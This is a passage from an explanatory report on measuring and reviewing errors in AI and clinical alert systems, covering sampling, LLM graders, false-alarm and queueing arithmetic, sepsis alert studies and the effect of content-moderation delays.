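Here κ is about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This describes the reviewers' agreement better, since both marked only ten of the 30 outputs that either marked. Even with a κ of 1, both reviewers could be wrong, because they might share a mistaken belief about a drug.

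Planted test cases can detect shared mistakes. The service adds outputs with known errors to the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their sensitivity is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. With this figure as s in the rule of three, a clean sample of 1,000 rules out rates above about 0.4% instead of 0.3%. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or the reviewers will spot them, and the service needs a way to stop anyone from acting on them, such as by trying to phone the patient. Real errors from the past, with the personal details changed, would probably work best.

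Announced tests are easier to organise but less informative. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012), which contains the rules of US federal agencies, requires people who read cervical smears and fail their test to score at least 90% on a 20-slide retest. If every slide counted equally, someone who reads 80% of slides correctly would still pass about one time in five. People also tend to concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

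### Rescreening negative smears

US federal rules require laboratories that read cervical smears to rescreen at least 10% of those the first reader called negative, to look for missed abnormalities. Rechecking negatives makes sense because further tests usually expose a false alarm, whereas a patient with a missed abnormality goes home reassured. Federal guidance also says first readers shouldn't know which slides will be rescreened, since they might read those more carefully.

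Rescreening a random 10% of negative smears is a slow way to find a careless reader. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 smears, of which 50 are abnormal, and misses ten of those, calling 960 smears negative. Rescreening 96 of the 960 will find, on average, one missed abnormality. For a reader who misses five, the average is 0.5. A laboratory would need many thousands of smears to tell the two readers apart, and nine out of ten patients with a missed abnormality would still get no correction.

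Targeted rescreening concentrates on patients with a higher risk of cancer. If the riskiest tenth of the negative smears contained 40% of the missed abnormalities (again an invented figure), rescreening that tenth would find four times as many as rescreening a random tenth. But it would provide little evidence of how often readers miss abnormalities in everyone else.

The federal rule combines both methods, because the 10% must include random cases as well as patients at higher risk. New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed a similar mixture under the name "targeted re-examination". To calculate a miss rate from such a mixture, a laboratory has to record how it chose each slide so that it can assign the right weights. New York's proposal also counts rescreened slides towards the reviewer's workload limit. AI services could usefully copy this, because reviewers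 who check outputs on top of a full day's work are likely to rush.

### Using clues to read long records

Reviewers can get through a random sample faster by searching each case for clues to a problem instead of reading every word. In *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tested this method on the records of randomly selected patients at three large US hospitals. Reviewers who weren't physicians first looked for clues called "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. A trigger led to a closer look at whether medical care had injured the patient, and a physician made the final check.

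In 795 records, the three methods that Classen and colleagues compared turned up 393 adverse events.

| Method | Adverse events found | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review with triggers | 354 | 90% |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 1% |

Chart review found about ten times as many events as the discharge codes and almost 90 times as many as staff reports. Staff reported almost nothing even at hospitals with well-funded safety programmes, so a service that relies on complaints may also miss most problems. At one hospital, a separate team read everything available about each patient. Of the patients this team found had suffered an adverse event, the trigger method identified 94.9%, the discharge codes 5.8% and the voluntary reports none.

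More than half of the 393 events caused only temporary harm that needed treatment, and Classen and colleagues didn't assess whether the events were preventable. According to the study, chart review found four of the eight events in the most severe category, death, and the discharge codes found the other four. A hospital that abandoned the codes might therefore have missed some of the worst cases. All the authors had ties to the institute that developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study.

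Adding triggers can increase the reading needed to find each adverse event. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review, compares this tool, which has 53 triggers, with an older one that has 18. Studies using the longer list found more adverse events, but an earlier review had reported better predictive values for the shorter one. Only about one study in seven reported predictive values, so hospitals often can't tell how much reading a trigger will require.

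The method would suit long chatbot conversations. A service could draw conversations at random and have reviewers scan them for clues, such as a user who returns with worse symptoms, mentions a second medicine or says they have followed the advice. Because the draw is random, the results still give an estimate of the overall error rate. If the service instead searched all its conversations for those clues and read only the matches, it would again miss any harm that left no clue.

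### Letting a language model choose or grade

Language models can now do much of the searching. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of language models that help detect, sort or document harmful drug reactions.

*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, another review, describes a comparison in which models averaged about 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Their positive predictive value was only about 15%, which means between five and six false alarms for every real event. If these averages are consistent with each other, only about 1% of the patient encounters involved a real adverse event. Staff who read only the flagged encounters would then review about 7% of the total and could find up to 95% of the events. The flags are therefore very useful for choosing what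 people read, but counting them as confirmed harms would overstate the number of events more than sixfold.

Other results in the same review are weaker. At two medical centres, models for detecting side effects of cancer immunotherapy had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.59. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one score, where 1 is perfect. A service can't assume that a model will be as sensitive to one kind of harm as it is to another.

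At Pinterest, a language model labels the whole daily sample, and people check a random subset of the labels. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time. In two policy areas, they used specialists' labels to compare the models' accuracy with that of a single trained reviewer. The sensitivity of individual models ranged from 14 percentage points below the reviewer's to 8 points above it. A majority vote of three model runs came closer to the reviewer's sensitivity, at 5 points below it in the first area and 0.4 points below it in the second. The vote's false alarm rate was 2.7 points lower than the reviewer's in the first area and 0.6 points higher in the second.

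Even a very low false alarm rate distorts the measurement of rare harms. If r is the model's sensitivity, f its false alarm rate and p the true harm rate, then

Measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the truth. Someone who knows r and f can work backwards:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

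The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of f, the false alarm rate, and estimating a rate of 0.1% requires thousands of outputs that people have checked and found harmless. The same calculation applies to human reviewers, although companies seldom publish their reviewers' false alarm rates.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns against replacing human reviewers just because a model agrees with them on average. It cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A model may therefore agree closely with experts on one aspect but only slightly more than chance on another.

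The paper's alternative is to have the model grade many outputs and people grade a carefully chosen subset, then use the people's grades to correct the model's average. In a simple version, a model grades 10,000 answers and marks 3% as harmful. People then read a random 500. The model had marked 15 of these (3%) as harmful, but the people mark only ten (2%), so the estimate for all 10,000 is lowered by one percentage point, to 2%. The more closely the model's grades predict the people's, the fewer answers people need to read. The random subset has to include answers the model marked as harmless, or the harmful answers it missed won't be counted.

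Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement and doesn't remove a post because of its label. A health service would find it hard to defend doing nothing if its sample turned up a patient with a dangerous prescription. It can phone the patient without distorting the estimate, as long as it still counts the error.

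## When does an alert bring a reviewer in time?

A service can learn from a random sample how often its AI fails, but a person in danger needs someone to look at their own case soon. An alert can make that happen if the danger is real and whoever receives the alert reads it and acts before the harm is done. False alarms slow this down because someone has to read them too.

### False alarms among 800 million users

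OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

Suppose software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 99% screened all these users and sent every suspected case to a reviewer. Both figures are generous assumptions. The software would correctly flag 99% of the 1.2 million, or 1,188,000 people, and wrongly flag 1% of the other 798.8 million, or 7,988,000 people.

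| | Signs of suicidal planning | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,188,000 | 7,988,000 | 9,176,000 |
| No alert | 12,000 | 790,812,000 | 790,824,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 798,800,000 | 800,000,000 |

Of about 9.2 million alerts a week, 1,188,000 would be true, a positive predictive value of 13%. At five minutes each, reading all the alerts would take about 765,000 hours a week, which would require about 19,000 reviewers each reading for 40 hours.

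Better specificity would help much more than better sensitivity. Raising sensitivity to 100% would find another 12,000 people and hardly change the workload. Raising specificity to 99.9% would remove nine-tenths of the false alarms. About 60% of alerts would then be true, and about 4,100 reviewers could read them all. Even with no false alarms, the 1.2 million real cases would need 2,500 reviewers.

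OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." (Recall is another name for sensitivity.) OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot. If the tool that produced the 0.15% figure had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about two-thirds of that 0.15% would be false alarms.

The result also depends on whether the software checks users or single messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the same 99% accuracy, fewer than 5% of alerts about single messages would be correct. If the software's errors were independent, a user who sent 100 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

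### How long a case waits

The 19,000 reviewers would be busy every minute of their shifts, so they would fall behind. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly waits grow as a team nears full capacity.

Take one reviewer who needs five minutes per case on average and can therefore handle 12 an hour. If 9 cases arrive per hour, the average case waits 15 minutes before the reviewer opens it. If 11.4 arrive, it waits 95 minutes. With λ for arrivals per hour and μ for the number the reviewer can handle per hour, the formula is

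Average wait = λ / [μ × (μ − λ)]

The average wait is 9 / (12 × 3) = 0.25 hours when 9 cases arrive an hour, and 11.4 / (12 × 0.6) = 1.58 hours when 11.4 arrive. A new case has an average of 3 cases ahead of it at the lower rate and 19 at the higher rate, and each takes five minutes.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that reading times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer never takes a break and reads cases in order of arrival. If cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly five minutes, no case would wait at either rate. Queues form because the reviewer can't use a quiet spell to read cases that haven't arrived yet.

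A second reviewer sharing the busier queue would cut the average wait from 95 minutes to about a minute and a half. A service that can't afford a second reviewer can have the first read urgent cases first. The table shows what happens at 11.4 arrivals an hour if the reviewer finishes the current case and then takes the oldest urgent one.

| Share of cases marked urgent | Average wait if urgent | Average wait if not |
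|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95 minutes |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 50% | 9 minutes | 181 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes | 655 minutes |

The average wait over all cases is 95 minutes in every row, because changing the order doesn't add reading time. Sorting works well when 10% of cases are marked urgent, since those cases are read 90 minutes sooner and the others ten minutes later, but it works poorly when 90% are marked urgent. An urgent case that the software wrongly marks as routine also waits longer than it would have without sorting.

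At 9 arrivals an hour, marking 10% as urgent would cut the wait for those urgent cases only from 15 minutes to 4. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) derived the same pattern for AI that sorts medical scans. The AI helps most where a department is busy and short of staff.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 chest scans from before and after a hospital began using AI to move scans with suspected blood clots in the lung up the queue. During working hours, the average time to a first report on scans with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

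The assumption that scans arrive at random fitted the data very well, and the assumption about reading times fitted well for most kinds of scan. A new scan came in every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. At those rates, if three radiologists were on duty, as the researchers assumed, they would have been busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% otherwise. The researchers' model predicted that with a fourth radiologist, the AI would save almost no time. However, the observed savings come from a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers had to drop about a third of the original scans because the recorded times were impossible.

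When several tools sort the same queue, one tool's alerts can delay cases flagged by another. In the simulations in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), using several tools together saved time for some groups of patients and delayed others. A chatbot company with separate flags for suicide, violence and eating disorders should expect the same, because moving one case ahead makes others wait longer.

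### A sepsis alert that clinicians answered

Much of the evidence on urgent alerts comes from studies of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill within a day, so clinicians have only hours to act on an alert.

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses machine learning to search patients' records for signs of sepsis as staff enter new data. A clinician who gets an alert opens a page in the record and enters a judgement. Adams and colleagues published the main study of its effect on patients in 2022. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and that the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had identified before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert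 a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert went unconfirmed in that time.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters, or about one for every 15. Clinicians entered a judgement for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they judged. The system flagged 82% of sepsis cases. If clinicians judged true alerts as quickly as false ones, about 60% of sepsis cases would have led to an alert that a clinician judged within three hours.

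The lower mortality is harder to interpret, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a medical record doesn't capture everything a doctor sees at the bedside. Clinicians may have confirmed the alert faster when the sepsis was obvious and easy to treat. Wards with enough nurses probably answer alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways.

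An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, half are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die and staff confirm 80% of alerts in time. The other half are on overstretched wards, where 18% die and staff confirm 40% in time. Even if confirming an alert had no effect on survival, 14% of the patients whose alerts were confirmed in time would die, compared with 16.5% of the others.

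Timing can cause a similar error. A patient who died two hours after the alert had less time to get a confirmation than one who survived the day, so some early deaths would count against slow responses even if a quick response couldn't have prevented them. The study also compared quick responses with slow or missing ones among patients who all had an alert, so it is better evidence that responding matters than that using TREWS reduces a hospital's deaths. According to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality*, the US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the system, and dozens of hospitals use it.

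### An alert that told doctors what they knew

Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, sells a more widely used sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published an outside test of the first version, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model set off alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught hadn't received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to look at about 38 patients with alerts to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

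In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues compared the model's predictions at the same hospital with the time when clinicians first ordered a test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. In 84.8% of the 3,766 stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

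One measure of accuracy was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
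| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by sending alerts about randomly chosen patients. Most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, probably because the model used their orders, including antibiotics, as evidence.

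Part of the drop occurs because records contain less information early in a stay, which makes sepsis hard for any model to predict early. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The reason alerts come too late makes no difference to the person who has to answer them.

A chatbot service could make the same mistake. If its flag for suicide risk relies heavily on the chatbot having already given out a crisis line number, the flag will look accurate in a test on old conversations but add little to what the chatbot had already detected. The test should use only the information available to the software while a reviewer could still have helped.

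Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. In the cases it caught, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the health system. The new version performed better than the old one at all four systems.

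The alert still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert would have caught about 42% of the total. The study could not count patients whose sepsis nobody ever treated, whom a good alert could help most, because its definition of sepsis required antibiotics and a culture.

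As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Whether patients do better

A more accurate alert doesn't necessarily lead to better care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death in emergency departments with sepsis alerts, but only one of its 22 studies was randomised. Hospitals often introduce an alert along with training and new routines, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of those other changes.

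Randomised trials have had mixed results. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) introduced alerts at four children's emergency departments in random order. Among children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of the suspicion with the alerts and 38.9% without them. Because the hour began when staff suspected sepsis, this measure would miss the benefit of an alert that made them suspect it sooner. But the trial also found no clear difference in how many children went into shock. Staff still called the alerts valuable and unobtrusive and kept using them afterwards, so reviewers' approval of an alert isn't proof that it works.

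Two trials in the review of internal medicine had better results. In one, with 598 emergency patients, the software put a sepsis flag in the record and notified a pharmacist. The typical time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. In the other, at a hospital in Thailand, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the typical time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, since an alert can't save much time where staff already act within the hour.

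*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a randomised trial in which AI read patients' heart tracings and alerted doctors to the high-risk ones. Heart disease killed 0.2% of high-risk patients in the alert group and 2.4% in the control group. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which fits the idea that the alert made doctors act. However, deaths from heart disease were a secondary outcome, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 99%.

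Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, also tested feedback to doctors about their own sepsis care. Language models checked almost in real time whether treatment met a national standard. Clinical Trials Arena reports that treatment met the standard in 82.9% of cases with the feedback and 70.1% without, but that the feedback had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days or on intensive care admissions. The trial covered only 301 patients, too few to detect a modest effect on deaths.

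### Alerts that nobody answers

People who get many false or useless alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Karin Molander, an emergency doctor who chairs the nonprofit Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that false alerts from many programs are so common that clinicians turn them off without acknowledging them.

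A low response rate doesn't prove that staff are careless. Overriding an alert, which means closing it without doing what it recommends, is the right response to a false alarm. A doctor who has already started antibiotics also has no reason to answer a sepsis alert. But people who have correctly dismissed 20 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it. As with unflagged outputs, a service can check for this by having someone reread a random sample of overridden alerts.

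School monitoring software has the same difficulty, with fewer people to deal with it. It scans what pupils write on school accounts or devices and alerts staff to possible self-harm or violence. A short story about a murder or a joke between friends can trigger an alert. If 15 pupils in a district of 10,000 showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, software with the 99% accuracy assumed for ChatGPT would send about 115 alerts, 100 of them false. Reading them would take under ten hours, so the number of alerts isn't the main problem here.

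Alerts are harder to review in time on nights and weekends. A school office that is open from 8 am to 4 pm on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. If a pupil writes something alarming just after the office closes on Friday, no one will read the alert until Monday, 64 hours later. The district could pay someone to be on call, but keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time staff. It could also ask the police to visit the pupil at home. But with the numbers above, about 87% of those visits would be to families whose child had shown no such signs, and an officer at the door at midnight can also do harm. Someone who knows the pupil, or at least reads the whole passage, should look at the alert before anyone sends the police.

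### Designing an alert

The threshold is the score at which software sends an alert. It determines how many harmful cases the software misses and how long the cases it flags wait for review. Suppose the preventable part of a harm has a half-life of one hour and one reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour. A low threshold catches 90% of the harmful cases and sends the reviewer 11.4 cases an hour, while a higher one catches 70% and sends 9. Allowing for variation in waiting times, the reviewer can still prevent an average of 46% of the harm in a case on finishing it under the low threshold, compared with 81% under the higher one. If every intervention works, the low threshold prevents about 42% of all the harm and the higher one 57%. If the half-life is 30 days, the wait hardly matters, and the low threshold prevents more of the harm, about 90% compared with 70%.

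A service also can't simply copy a threshold that works elsewhere. The four health systems in the 2026 test of Epic's model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

Urgency tiers work best if the top tier is small and based on how soon harm may occur as well as how likely it is. A user who writes that they have just swallowed a bottle of pills should be reviewed before one whose delusion has grown for a month, even if the software gives the delusion a higher confidence score. Cases in the lower tiers need to move up after a maximum wait, or they could go unread in a busy week.

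Each alert should go to a named person who is on duty and has the authority to act. If it goes to a shared inbox, everyone can assume a colleague has dealt with it. The trial that notified a pharmacist fits this advice, although it can't separate the effect of the notification from that of the flag. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes another study that fits, in which a high risk score led to a short meeting between the patient's nurse and doctor. The researchers compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should otherwise be nearly identical. The share whose care had to be stepped up was 10.4 percentage points lower among those just above. That estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and the sickest may respond differently.

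If recipients must acknowledge an alert, the service can tell whether anyone has seen it, but not whether anyone has helped. In the trial of late cancer warnings, some patients got no follow-up even after reviewers had reached their clinician or nurse by phone. The alert should therefore stay open until someone records what they did or why nothing was needed. TREWS prompted clinicians for a judgement, which also gave the hospitals a running count of false alarms. But staff will learn to click through all alerts if even minor ones require an answer, so it makes sense to require answers only for the urgent tier.

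An urgent alert also needs a fallback in case nobody answers, whether the recipient is a nurse, a school counsellor or, as with ChatGPT's alerts about teenagers, a parent who may be asleep. If each person on a list answers within ten minutes 70% of the time, and the alert passes to the next person after ten minutes, a list of three gives a 97% chance of an answer within half an hour. This assumes that one person's absence doesn't make another's more likely. If all three go home at 5 pm on Friday, listing three people instead of one doesn't help after that. Changing the channel can also help, as phone calls did in the cancer trial.

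Putting the right context in the alert saves reading time, and in a busy queue a small saving per case can greatly shorten the wait. If a reviewer needs four minutes per case instead of five, the average wait at 11.4 arrivals an hour falls from 95 minutes to about 13. For the woman with the sore back, the alert could have listed her warfarin use, the chatbot's approval of ibuprofen at 9 pm, the possibility that she had already taken some, and her phone number. It should also show the messages, so that the reviewer doesn't have to trust the software's summary. If someone is already looking after the person, the most useful context is what has changed since they last checked.

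Grouping repeated alerts about the same case keeps them from filling the queue. Epic's new model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold could set off dozens of alerts a day. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. It cut alerts substantially, but most of those that remained were still false. Silencing alerts is also risky when harm develops quickly, because a patient or a chatbot user can get much worse within eight hours. A safer rule would add new warnings to the open case and send another alert only if they move the case into a higher urgency tier.

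## How much harm does removing a post late prevent?

When an alert about a social media post arrives, strangers are usually already reading and sharing the post. Removing it protects only the people who haven't seen it yet, and on the fastest platforms most of a post's eventual readers see it within hours. The harm a late removal prevents depends on how long the post would have kept attracting readers and how many further posts it would have led to.

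### Most of the audience comes early

A post's half-life is the time it takes to collect half of its total likes, comments and shares. Schneider and Rizoiu, whose model of harmful Twitter posts came up earlier, quote half-lives that the consultant Scott Graffius published in 2023. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026) updates them using more than 5.6 million posts. The last column of the table assumes engagement keeps halving at the 2026 rate.

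| Platform | Half-life, 2023 | Half-life, 2026 | Engagement still to come after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 24 minutes | 52 minutes | Practically none |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 86 minutes | Practically none |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 18.3 hours | 40% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 10.6 days | 94% |

Feeds favour recent posts that are already popular, so a post on X or Facebook usually catches on within hours or gives way to newer ones. People can keep finding a YouTube video through searches and recommendations for months. If a moderator takes a day to act, most of a post's audience on X has therefore already seen it, but very little of a video's audience on YouTube has.

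These half-lives are rough estimates. Graffius puts the half-life of a TikTok video at zero minutes, with exceptions for videos that go viral, which are the ones moderators worry about most. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of exposure, because a video can upset someone who never clicks on anything.

A half-life can also make late removal look more futile than it is. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) tracked public Facebook posts by news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*, a post typically collected half of its engagement in three hours, but only 83.5% within 48 hours. Removing a post after two days can therefore still prevent 16.5% of its engagement. If engagement had kept halving every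 three hours, less than 0.002% would have been left by then.

### What removals on Facebook prevented

Edelson and colleagues propose judging moderation by "prevented dissemination", the share of a post's predicted engagement that its removal prevents. They built a model that predicts a post's total engagement. If the model predicts 1,000 reactions and the post has 750 when it is removed, the removal has prevented 25% of the predicted engagement.

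The study covered 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023, of which about 16,000 disappeared. The removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement. Edelson told Northeastern University that a fast feed and slow moderation are a problem only in combination. The researchers didn't establish why each post disappeared, but Edelson said most were spam of some kind, so the result may not hold for threats or abuse.

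*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* had found much the same in posts by US news publishers from the winter of 2020–21. In normal times, the posts that disappeared did so after a median of 21 hours, which prevented 21% of their predicted engagement. The formula for harm averted gives 20% with the study's nine-hour half-life. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook took six days to start removing older posts in larger numbers. Those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of the engagement, because almost everyone who was going to react had already done so.

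Both studies probably underestimate the overall effect of moderation. The Capitol study checked for posts once a day, and Edelson's team checked the English-language pages every six hours, so both could miss posts that Facebook removed within an hour. Neither could see posts that software blocked before publication. Their figures describe the posts that survived the first few hours, which are the ones a late reviewer sees.

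Edelson and colleagues also found that the top 1% of English-language posts drew 58% of engagement. Suppose engagement with harmful posts is just as concentrated, and moderators could identify the top 1% and remove them once they had collected a fifth of their engagement. This would prevent about 46% of all engagement with harmful posts, even if the other 99% stayed up. Nobody can predict popularity that well, but a team that can't read everything should still start with the posts that are about to spread.

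### When one post leads to others

Counting one post's engagement leaves out the posts that other people write in response. Schneider and Rizoiu included them by using a "self-exciting" process, in which each post raises the chance of further posts for a while. Let n be the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post leads to directly. Those posts lead to others in turn, so the whole chain averages

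1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

posts, as long as n is below 1. If moderators remove every harmful post after a fixed delay, each one has time to lead to only m further posts, and the chain shrinks to 1 / (1 − m). The share of harmful posts prevented is then

(n − m) / (1 − m)

This formula explains their most surprising finding, that late removal works best against the posts that spread most. Suppose removal after a day always prevents 14% of the direct responses. If n is 0.5, the average chain falls from 2 posts to about 1.75, a reduction of 12%. If n is 0.9, it falls from 10 posts to about 4.4, a reduction of 56%. Moderators have more chances to interrupt a long chain, and each interruption also prevents all the posts that would have followed.

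Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to two sets of tweets from the second half of 2022. For the climate hashtag, removal after 24 hours typically gives the 29% reduction mentioned earlier, with a range of 15% to 50% across discussions. For a nationalist hashtag, #americafirst, n was only 0.44 and the typical reduction was 13%. Moderators would have to act within about 2 hours 13 minutes for a 20% reduction there. In an article for general readers, Rizoiu and Schneider say that moderation after 24 hours could cut harmful offspring "by up to 50%". That figure is the top of the range for the climate hashtag, and a platform should expect a smaller reduction for an average post.

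The researchers recommend that people who flag posts focus on those with an n above 0.8. They would estimate a new post's n from earlier discussions of the same topic, because much of the post's audience has already seen it by the time its own spread is obvious.

The model uses no data on actual removals, and it assumes that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread alike. The 29% figure also assumes that moderators find every harmful descendant, and most of the reduction comes from removing those later posts. If moderators removed only the original climate post, the average chain would shrink from 4 posts to about 3.6, a reduction of about 10%.

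### How long illegal posts stay up in the EU

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, started with the delays that platforms report. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database, which includes the dates of posting and removal. The researchers took about 512,600 decisions from 2024 in which Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok or Snapchat removed content specifically because it was illegal. They left out X because its data looked suspicious.

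The average time to removal for illegal content ranged from 1 to 54 days on TikTok and from 12 to 2,362 days (about six and a half years) on YouTube, depending on the type of content.

Some of these delays may be a poor measure of how fast moderators work, because a video can sit unnoticed for years before anyone complains about it. The researchers also saw only a small, possibly slow part of moderation, because platforms attribute more than 99% of the decisions in the database to their own rules and not to the law. On the other hand, the database contains only posts that platforms eventually removed, and including illegal posts that are still up would make the averages longer.

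To see what such delays do, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts with about 1.8 million follower links, based on real Twitter data. At each step, a simulated user can post something new, reshare something from their feed or do nothing. About 1% of new messages are illegal. Each illegal message has a fixed chance of being removed from all feeds at every step. The researchers compared the results with runs without removals.

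When removal took less than about nine hours on average, it cut the spread of illegal content by 95–100%. When it took one day on average, it cut reach (the number of people who saw any illegal content) and impressions (the number of times they saw it) by only about 60%. Removal that took more than 46 days on average had no effect. Truong and colleagues conclude that removal after the delays they found in the EU data mostly fails to protect users.

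That conclusion is convincing for platforms with fast feeds but weaker for YouTube, which supplied four-fifths of the decisions. The simulation imitates networks like X and Instagram, where people reshare what the accounts they follow have posted. With Graffius's half-life of 10.6 days, removing a YouTube video after 12 days would still prevent about 46% of its engagement.

### Why the estimates differ

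| Source | Time to removal | What the researchers counted | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Rizoiu, climate hashtag | Exactly 24 hours | Harmful posts | 29% |
| Schneider and Rizoiu, #americafirst | Exactly 24 hours | Harmful posts | 13% |
| Truong and colleagues | 24 hours on average | People reached, impressions | About 60% |
| *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* | Median of 21 hours | Engagement | 21% |
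| Edelson and colleagues | Varied | Engagement | 24–30% |

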